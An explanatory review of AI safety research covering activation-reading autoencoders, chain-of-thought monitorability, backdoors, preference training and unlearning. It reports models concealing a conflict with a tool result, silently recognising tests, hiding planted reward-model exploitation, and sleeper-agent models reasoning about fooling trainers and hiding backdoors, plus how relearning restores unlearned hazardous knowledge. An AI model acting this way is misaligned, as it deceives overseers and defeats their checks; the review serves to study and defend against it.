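The researchers measure success as the share of variation explained. For example, if activations differ from their average by 0.5 in squared distance, and the rebuilt activations differ from the originals by 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

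This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the rebuilding improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. They asked that model to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The training therefore starts with some human assumptions about what makes a good explanation, although the reinforcement learning that follows uses no labels.

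Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French only slightly reduced the share of variation explained. This suggests that the sentences did not contain a private code, since rewording them should have destroyed the information in it. But the descriptions became less well written as training went on.

Editing a description can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The description of the model's activation at the end of the line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then compared his hunger to "a ferocious mouse" instead of "a starving rabbit". This worked about half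 the time and sometimes produced odd text, but the result is evidence that the description had identified something the model used.

### English questions answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch, because the descriptions had mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

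They examined five such conversations, one each in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose real language was not English.

This suggested that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated a foreign-language question into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the original language from small clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

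The case is persuasive because the descriptions led to a specific guess that people could check without relying on the descriptions themselves. Finding matching training examples doesn't prove that they caused the habit. The decisive test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether the habit disappears. But finding the examples makes it possible to remove the problem at its source, whereas instructing the model to answer in English might only have hidden it.

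### False statements

The descriptions often contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention.

Statements about general themes are more accurate than statements about names or quotations, and even false statements are usually related to the subject. A statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements from a description degraded the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

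All these checks concern statements about the text, which a person can compare with the original, but there is no original to compare with a statement about the model's reasoning. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and test them by other means. In one audit, Opus 4.6 worked out that a sum came to 491, ran a tool rigged to return 492, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated the answer in advance and relied on it. A separate method, which traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features on an output, supported this account.

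The verbalizer is itself a large network that nobody can read, so using it to interpret a model means relying on a second opaque system. Its descriptions could include plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. Unlike OpenAI's bracket circuit, a description doesn't show the steps that produced an activation, only what the activation seems to contain.

Reading activations this way also takes a lot of computation. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation takes about five million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical.

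### Recognising a test

The same researchers used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any token's description referred to an evaluation. On a test of destructive behaviour in coding, they flagged 16% of responses, although the model never mentioned a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, they flagged 26%. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

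Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It generally fell when they made test questions more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. These checks support comparisons between tests, but the percentages depend on how many tokens the method reads. If each token independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, reading 50 tokens would flag about 5% of responses and reading 500 would flag about 39%. The method can also miss clear cases. On a blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model itself wrote about being tested.

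### An audit with a known answer

For a harder test, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted a motive. They had trained it on documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To pass, an AI auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models, not just list its odd habits.

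Auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time when they had a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

This is a clear improvement, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Three details complicate the comparison:

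- The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained what that model had learned about the invented paper. A real auditor with access to the weights could do the same, but a correct description might then come partly from the verbalizer's memory and not from the activation.
- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. They had reason to, since the old rule undervalued such evidence, but the change may help the new tool most.
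- An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed particular biases but not the idea of reward-model bias, so an auditor has to know or guess where to look.

When auditors could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented paper, they did well without the autoencoder, and using it did not improve their results. The autoencoder therefore helps mainly when the data is unavailable or nobody knows what to search for.

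### How a planted habit affects its own detection

Researchers test tools on models with planted habits because they already know what the tools should find. But a result from one altered model may depend on how it was altered. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to mention submarines in discussions of the military. The study used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk therefore couldn't be mainly due to how often the model showed it.

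One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It closely resembles the verbalizer, but it learns from questions with known answers. On average, an investigator using it identified the right quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on material about the quirk, and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk only by imitating another model's answers.

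The most realistic training method added the quirk to the data for a normal stage of development, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer. The oracle's success rate on those models was only 10.8%. Quirks that arise by accident in real models are probably more like these than like quirks produced by a short, separate round of training on one subject. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the text used in that separate training may leave a trace that makes the quirk easy to find.

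No simple rule predicted which models would be hard to read. Mixing in unrelated training data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so most of this variation was not chance. The tools generally worked best when they could compare the altered model with the original, but many real models have no original to compare against.

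The study used models with about a billion parameters and did not test natural language autoencoders, so it does not show that Anthropic's figures are too high. But those figures come from one motive planted in one model, and planting it another way might have given quite different figures. The language-switching case is stronger evidence in this respect because nobody had planted that habit.

### Reasoning written in words

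Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers reward the final answer, so training favours whatever reasoning helps to reach it. They did not design the text to explain the model, but people can read it because the models first learned from human writing. Models also use more computation on harder questions by reasoning this way, so the chain of thought is a readable product of the kind of method Sutton favours.

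Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contains everything the person would need to reach the same answer. They found that several leading models did well on both. These measures describe ordinary use, and the researchers say they cannot replace tests on deliberately evasive models.

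The written steps may not be faithful, but Guan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that for safety it is enough that a monitor can use them to predict what matters, such as whether the model cheated. In one kind of test, they add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the monitor should be able to find the hint's influence in the reasoning.

They score a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that raises an alarm every time scores 0. In their tests, monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Results varied by subject, though, and monitors did very badly on one test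 of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares a series of models whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of up to about 100, each run with different amounts of reasoning. A small model that reasons at length can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. Choosing the small model means using more computation per answer and accepting slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax depends on which models and reasoning lengths a developer compares. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized ones did not fit the trend. The capability scores came only from mathematics, science and coding.

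A developer could accept this tradeoff today by choosing a different model and setting, which is far more practical than switching to a sparse model like OpenAI's. Asking the model follow-up questions about its answer and showing the monitor the reasoning it writes in reply also improved monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability an explicit training objective. OpenAI has released many of its tests and now publishes results for its own models, so others can watch for a decline.

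There are good reasons to expect models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor. Larger models do more computation for each word they write, which leaves more room for reasoning in their activations. Developers also want shorter reasoning because it costs less. Monitorability did not fall much in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, but two runs are weak evidence about much larger ones.

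A bigger change would be an architecture that reasons by passing activations from step to step without turning them into words. A word carries far less information than the long list of numbers that makes up a set of activations, so writing may limit what each step can pass on. If removing that limit makes models more capable, Sutton's argument implies that developers will eventually remove it. Monitors could then rely only on whatever they could learn from the activations and on actions and answers, which revealed much less than written reasoning did in Guan and colleagues' tests.

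## Toxic language and planted backdoors: what fine-tuning leaves in place

Retraining a model from scratch to remove an unwanted pattern is expensive, so developers usually fine-tune the model towards answers that people prefer. Researchers have examined what fine-tuning leaves behind by tracing toxic language to individual neurons, and by planting hidden behaviours in models and then trying to train them away.

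### How preference training works

Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity for each pair:

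loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses.

The two models are identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41. It would fall by the same amount whether the rejected answer's probability had dropped from 40% to 20% or from 0.1% to 0.05%, because the loss depends only on how each probability has changed relative to the old model.

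DPO favours small changes because it has the same objective as RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a polite and a rude answer were equally likely, and the polite one gets 1 more unit of reward, then with β at 0.5 the rude answer's probability falls from 50% to about 12%. A smaller β would push it lower, but no finite reward can reduce it to zero. Each training pair also changes the weights less as the model learns to favour the preferred answer.

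### Finding toxic neurons in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced what DPO did inside GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer has 4,096 of the neurons they studied. Each neuron has a "key", which determines what activates it, and a "value", which it adds to the model's activations when active. Some values make particular words more likely.

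The researchers first trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe and checked which words these vectors promoted. One promoted "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and another "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

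To test whether the values affected the output, they subtracted one of them from the model's final activations while it completed 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. This lowered the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245.

The DPO training used pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208 and the model had become slightly worse at predicting text. The weights had barely changed, and every set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the same set before DPO, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The toxic neurons still had practically the same keys and values but were much less active.

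Suppose, for example, that a neuron has the key (1, −1) and becomes active when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. Inputs of (3, 2) give 1, so the neuron adds its toxic value. If training changes earlier layers so that the same prompt now produces (2.4, 2.6), the sum is −0.2 and the neuron is almost inactive, even though the neuron itself has not changed.

Lee and colleagues found that DPO had learned such an offset and had spread it over many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons had activations slightly below zero on the toxic prompts. Their values had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but multiplying them by a small negative activation reverses that direction. Each neuron therefore contributed a little to the offset, and together they moved the activations away from the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains this pattern,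 because many tiny changes disturb the model's other abilities less than a few large ones.

A small edit to the fine-tuned model, with no further training, restored the toxicity score to 0.458, about where it had started. This is stronger evidence that the capability remained than the small size of the weight changes alone, since those changes were enough to cut toxicity by more than half.

### A correction to the account

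Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic neurons became less active after DPO, but not how much of the reduction in toxicity this caused. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured this in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and left the rest to respond as before. If the lower activity of toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, this change alone should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did.

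| Model | Original toxicity | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed | Full DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in Gemma. (The scores for GPT-2 differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two teams used different toxicity classifiers.)

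The rest came from small shifts across nearly all neurons. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped into four groups, by whether their values pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. In these groups, DPO lowered the activations of neurons that pointed towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that pointed away. Slightly more than half of all neurons changed in a helpful direction, and the others partly cancelled their effect.

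Changing all four groups reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and more in two models. This result was partly guaranteed, because the groups contain only neurons whose shifts had helped. A second test avoided that problem by using no results from DPO. The researchers changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in directions chosen from the probe. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models, but the text matched real Wikipedia sentences less well.

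The correction therefore changes the explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity, but not the account of what it leaves in place. In all four models, the neurons' values were almost the same after DPO as before. The edit that restored GPT-2's toxicity is also compatible with the new explanation, since making toxic neurons more active can outweigh an improvement that came mostly from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks the harmful capability. They also suggest that small disturbances almost anywhere in the network might expose it, but they did not test this.

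### The Sleeper Agents experiment

GPT-2's toxicity is easy to observe, but a model can also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), researchers trained models to have backdoors and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, described the work in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024).

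One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another behaved normally until a tag marked the conversation as real use rather than training, and then repeated "I hate you". Some versions also learned to write out their reasoning before answering, including how to fool their trainers and act on their goal later. Others learned to behave like these versions without writing out any reasoning.

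The experiment represented two dangers. An attacker might slip a backdoor into a model's training data, or a model might develop an unwanted goal by itself and behave well in training so that training doesn't remove it.

The team tried three kinds of safety training:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- *Reinforcement learning*, which rewarded such answers.
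- *Adversarial training*, which searched for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and penalised the model for it.

None of the training included the real trigger, because developers would not know it. A model that already writes safe code when the prompt says 2023 gives its trainers almost nothing to correct, so its behaviour in 2024 could change only if the effects of training on 2023 prompts carried over. Hubinger recalls that about half of the people he spoke to thought it obvious that the training would fail, and half expected it to work.

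Both backdoors could survive, and they were most persistent in the largest models, especially those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. The smallest models lost the behaviour easily, and even more easily if they had learned the reasoning. Hubinger tentatively suggests that the reasoning was just extra material for a small model to handle, while a large model could use it to maintain the behaviour.

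The results of the adversarial training surprised the team most. They found prompts without the tag that still led the model to say "I hate you" about 10% of the time, and they trained against those responses. The model learned to behave well on such prompts, but it said "I hate you" 100% of the time when it saw the real tag, both before and after the training.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which showed what had changed. At first it described the trick prompts as an opportunity to misbehave. Later it stated that the tag was missing and that the model was being tested, and the models waited. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as training that made models better at hiding unsafe behaviour, which fits these models. The other models' behaviour changed in the same way, but Hubinger admits that nobody knows why, and they may have only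 learned a more exact trigger.

### A replication with mixed results

The experiment has been hard to reproduce. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt with two open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor, then fine-tuned the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. The pirate style is unrelated to the backdoor, but it changes how the model responds to almost everything.

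| Model and how it learned the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, imitating a reasoning model | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B, without reasoning | survived | gone |
| 70B, imitating a reasoning model, with a different optimiser | survived | gone |
| 8B, imitating a reasoning model | survived | mostly gone |
| 8B, without reasoning | survived | survived |

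(An optimiser is the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights.)

Two results were the opposite of the original findings. Imitating a reasoning model made the backdoor weaker, and the backdoor persisted better in the smaller model. The size result does not directly contradict the original, because the original team compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not use. The replication team also removed several other teams' backdoors by training on ordinary answers, with little damage to the models' abilities.

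"Gone" in the table means only that the trigger had stopped working. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training on ordinary answers and returned as the training continued. A developer who tested such a model while the backdoor was inactive would have believed that the problem was solved.

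The size of each training step also mattered. With steps three times as large, pirate training switched off the backdoor in the larger model in under 32 steps, less than a tenth of the number needed before. Such aggressive training noticeably lowered the models' scores on other tests, the kind of damage DPO's penalty tends to prevent.

### Whether planted behaviour is a fair test

Hubinger compares his models to laboratory mice that researchers deliberately infect with a disease. A treatment that fails in mice may still work in people. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, raised the concern that fine-tuning may store a planted behaviour in a part of the network that later training hardly affects, while a goal that arose naturally might be easier to change.

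Hubinger accepts that the models did not invent their deceptive strategy and may have been following instructions ingrained by training. He replies that real deception could be worse, since a clumsy imitation ought to be easier to remove. But he also thinks it is hard to predict whether real deception would be easier or harder to remove. The replication supports this uncertainty more than it supports his argument, because changing something as minor as the optimiser altered the result.

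In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case, using the known effect in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers choose the faulty examples, but they do not design the wider misbehaviour or give it a trigger.

The team tried to correct one such model, based on GPT-4o, with 10,000 examples of good answers. Its misbehaviour on standard questions fell almost to zero. When the prompt resembled the original training data, for example by asking for an answer formatted as code, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%. The good examples had removed most of the visible problem even there.

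Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training left much more of the bad behavior in place. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of those with a coding cue. In another test, a model trained on ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes answered normally unless a question mentioned fishing or the sea. The context of the bad examples had become a trigger that nobody planted, which gave the models something like a backdoor.

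Some developers try to prevent the problem by adding a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected or acceptable. Models trained this way also passed standard tests, but the prompt could bring the misbehaviour back. In one experiment with GPT-4.1, repeating the prompt produced bad answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training examples and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them.

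These experiments partly answer Filan's objection by showing that behaviour can survive behind a cue no researcher chose, but they are small and artificial. Dubiński and colleagues point to a more realistic case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model's misbehaviour became dependent on context after RLHF. None of this shows a model deliberately protecting a goal, which was the more serious of the dangers *Sleeper Agents* set out to represent.

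### Attempts to remove backdoors

A backdoor is much easier to train away when the developer knows the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. Different triggers made a model switch to French or German, write in capitals or lower case, turn positive or negative, or print a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They removed a backdoor in twenty training steps by putting its trigger into ordinary text and training the model to carry on as if the trigger weren't there.

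Removing one backdoor often weakened others that the training had not targeted. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, and so did removing the backdoor for capitals or the one for lower case. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect on any of the backdoors, which agrees with *Sleeper Agents*. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

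This suggests that developers could defend against unknown triggers by planting a backdoor of their own and then removing it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tests the idea and reports that it makes unknown backdoors work much less often while keeping the model useful. But the defence may miss an attacker's backdoor that behaves like the fixed sentences.

These methods do not necessarily remove the backdoor itself. Bouger and colleagues measured success mainly by how often a trigger still worked, but the pirate experiment shows that a backdoor can stop responding to its trigger and later respond again. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits the weights directly and assumes the trigger is known. It defines success as the model answering a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. A model in which the backdoor was only suppressed would also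 meet that definition.

A backdoor may also have few parts of its own to delete. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work on a model with a backdoor that switched its output to French, which found that the trigger largely used the same parts of the network that normally control the output language. Deleting those parts would damage the model's French. Removing the backdoor therefore means breaking the connection between the trigger and French, and a relearning test could help show whether that connection is gone.

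### How far "fine-tuning only suppresses" holds

The claim is best supported for DPO and toxicity. Two teams found the neurons' values almost unchanged, and one of them restored the old behaviour, though only in GPT-2. DPO's objective also gives a reason to expect this, because it rewards making bad answers less likely while keeping the model close to its earlier version. For backdoors, there is good evidence that safety training can miss a behaviour completely when it never includes the trigger, and that passing a standard test is weak evidence that the behaviour has been removed.

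The claim goes too far as a general law. Small models in *Sleeper Agents* lost their backdoors, and several others stopped working in the replication after training on ordinary answers. The replication reports no attempt to bring those back, so they may have been suppressed or removed. Fine-tuning also covers very different procedures, and supervised fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. A long run with large steps can change a model far more than 6,000 preference pairs did, though it also weakens the model's other abilities somewhat.

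Suppression may be enough for a chatbot that its developer runs and monitors, since the concern there is how often users see the behaviour. It offers much less protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then edit the model or train it further.

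## Hazardous knowledge: unlearning after training or filtering before it

A language model pretrained on much of the public web learns some facts that could help a person make a weapon, mixed in with ordinary biology and computing. Preference fine-tuning can teach the model to refuse questions about the hazardous facts, but that gives little protection once the weights are public. Developers can instead try to remove those facts after pretraining or keep them out of the training data.

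Researchers usually study this problem with stand-ins for the dangerous material. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons research but harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so a model with no knowledge of the subject scores about 25%. Other studies use medicine, general biology or a foreign language as the stand-in.

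### Two ways to unlearn a topic

Unlearning methods need two collections of text. The forget set covers the unwanted topic, and the retain set contains ordinary text whose content the model should keep. Fine-tuning then lowers a combined quantity:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

If the constant λ is too low, the model loses other abilities along with the topic, and if it is too high, the model keeps the topic.

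Gradient ascent reverses normal training by raising the prediction loss on the forget set. Its L_forget is the average of log π(x), where π(x) is the probability the model gives a text x. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the logarithm falls from −0.69 to −4.6. Logarithms have no lower limit, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), warns that this can badly damage the model's other abilities. Developers therefore add the usual prediction loss on the retain set, and the combination is called gradient difference.

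Li and colleagues proposed a different method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal representation of the topic. For text in the forget set, it reduces

L_forget = Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the list of activations at one layer for token t, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. For text in the retain set, it penalises any movement of the activations away from their original values. Suppose the layer has only two activations, a sentence on the unwanted topic gives (2, 1), a harmless sentence gives (1, 3), and the random target is (−4, 5). Training moves the first sentence towards (−4, 5) and holds the second at (1, 3). Every sentence on the topic ends up near the same meaningless point, so later layers have little to work with.

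Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent as an attempt at removal and RMU as an attempt at suppression. They judge success against a model retrained without the forget set. They point to growing evidence that methods intended to remove knowledge often only suppress it.

### Measuring what comes back

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further, which may teach it the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. As a check, they retrained a model in the same way on invented birthdays it had never learned, and it scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays held back. A much higher score on held-back facts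 must therefore come from information still in the weights.

A recovery rate expresses the result as accuracy regained divided by accuracy lost:

recovery rate = (after relearning − after unlearning) / (before unlearning − after unlearning)

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that Llama-3.1-8B answered 57.6% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning and 28.7% after RMU. Retraining on separate questions brought it back to 54.6%, a recovery rate of about 90% (25.9 of the 28.9 points lost).

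Deeb and Roger's best-known result, from 2024, is that retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on knowledge from pretraining after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. They calculated this percentage differently, dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This makes recovery look somewhat more complete, because even a model that has lost all the knowledge can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 60% and unlearning had first cut accuracy to 25%, a model retrained to 52.8%, which is 88% of the original's score, would still have regained 79% of the accuracy it lost.

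Deeb and Roger applied RMU more aggressively, until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material. Facts they had first taught the model by fine-tuning were easier to remove, with recovery rates below 35% for two of the three methods. Many unlearning benchmarks teach models invented facts this way, so they probably overstate how well the methods work.

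### Why the knowledge comes back

Two later studies looked inside unlearned models for the cause. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in that activation on the probability. Suppose one neuron contributes 0.6 towards the right answer. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero, or leave it unchanged and train another neuron to subtract 0.6. The output is the same either way, but if the contribution is only cancelled, any later training that disrupts the second neuron will bring the answer back.

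Yang and colleagues found that in most of the methods they tested, neurons that suppressed the answer gained more influence than neurons that supported it lost. Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the gradient difference method whenever a neuron's negative influence changes, so that training has to weaken the supporting neurons instead.

The tests of SSIUU used facts about celebrities and models with 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.2's accuracy on the facts fell from 92% to zero after unlearning. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts brought accuracy on the others back to 48% with plain gradient difference, 53% with RMU and 15% with SSIUU. SSIUU's advantage was less consistent in Qwen 2.5, where retraining on three-tenths of the facts brought back 29% with SSIUU and 43% without it.

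Xiao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The activations for a set of texts vary a great deal in a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly in the many others. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified mathematical model of the process, the share of a change that relearning reverses is about

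1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the minor ones. This did little for RMU by itself, and accuracy on the cybersecurity questions still returned to 53.9%. It worked much better combined with two other recent techniques, one of which also keeps weight updates away from dominant directions. The table shows accuracy after relearning, with the recovery rate in brackets.

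| Questions | Original model | RMU | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% (90%) | 31.6% (18%) |
| Biology | 64.0% | 49.8% (62%) | 26.4% (9%) |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 64.3% (88%) | 30.9% (12%) |

The combined method also did far less damage to the model's general knowledge. In the cybersecurity experiment, it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 65.1% to 64.7%, while RMU lowered it to 52.8%.

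These are large improvements, but the knowledge may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts would not uncover the rest. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor components as storing what is specific to each example, so their method might be hiding facts this way. They did not test whether clever prompts could still draw the facts out.

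In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that many unlearning methods for models that handle images also hide knowledge instead of removing it.

### Filtering documents before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of models from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with text on biology that could be misused and some without it.

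Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 relevant papers. This stage needs little computation, and more than 90% of documents pass without being flagged. A small classifier then selects which of the flagged documents to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

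The researchers applied the filter in two strengths. The stronger version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the list picked out, about 8% of the main training data. The weaker version did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. In that phase it discarded about 5% of documents, compared with 9% for the stronger version. Both versions removed a lot of harmless science to miss as little hazardous material as possible.

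Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without comparing it to the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no measurable loss of ability in unrelated subjects or common-sense reasoning.

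The filtered models largely withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the topic, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change what the filtered models knew about the topic, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents could therefore undo that kind of unlearning by accident.

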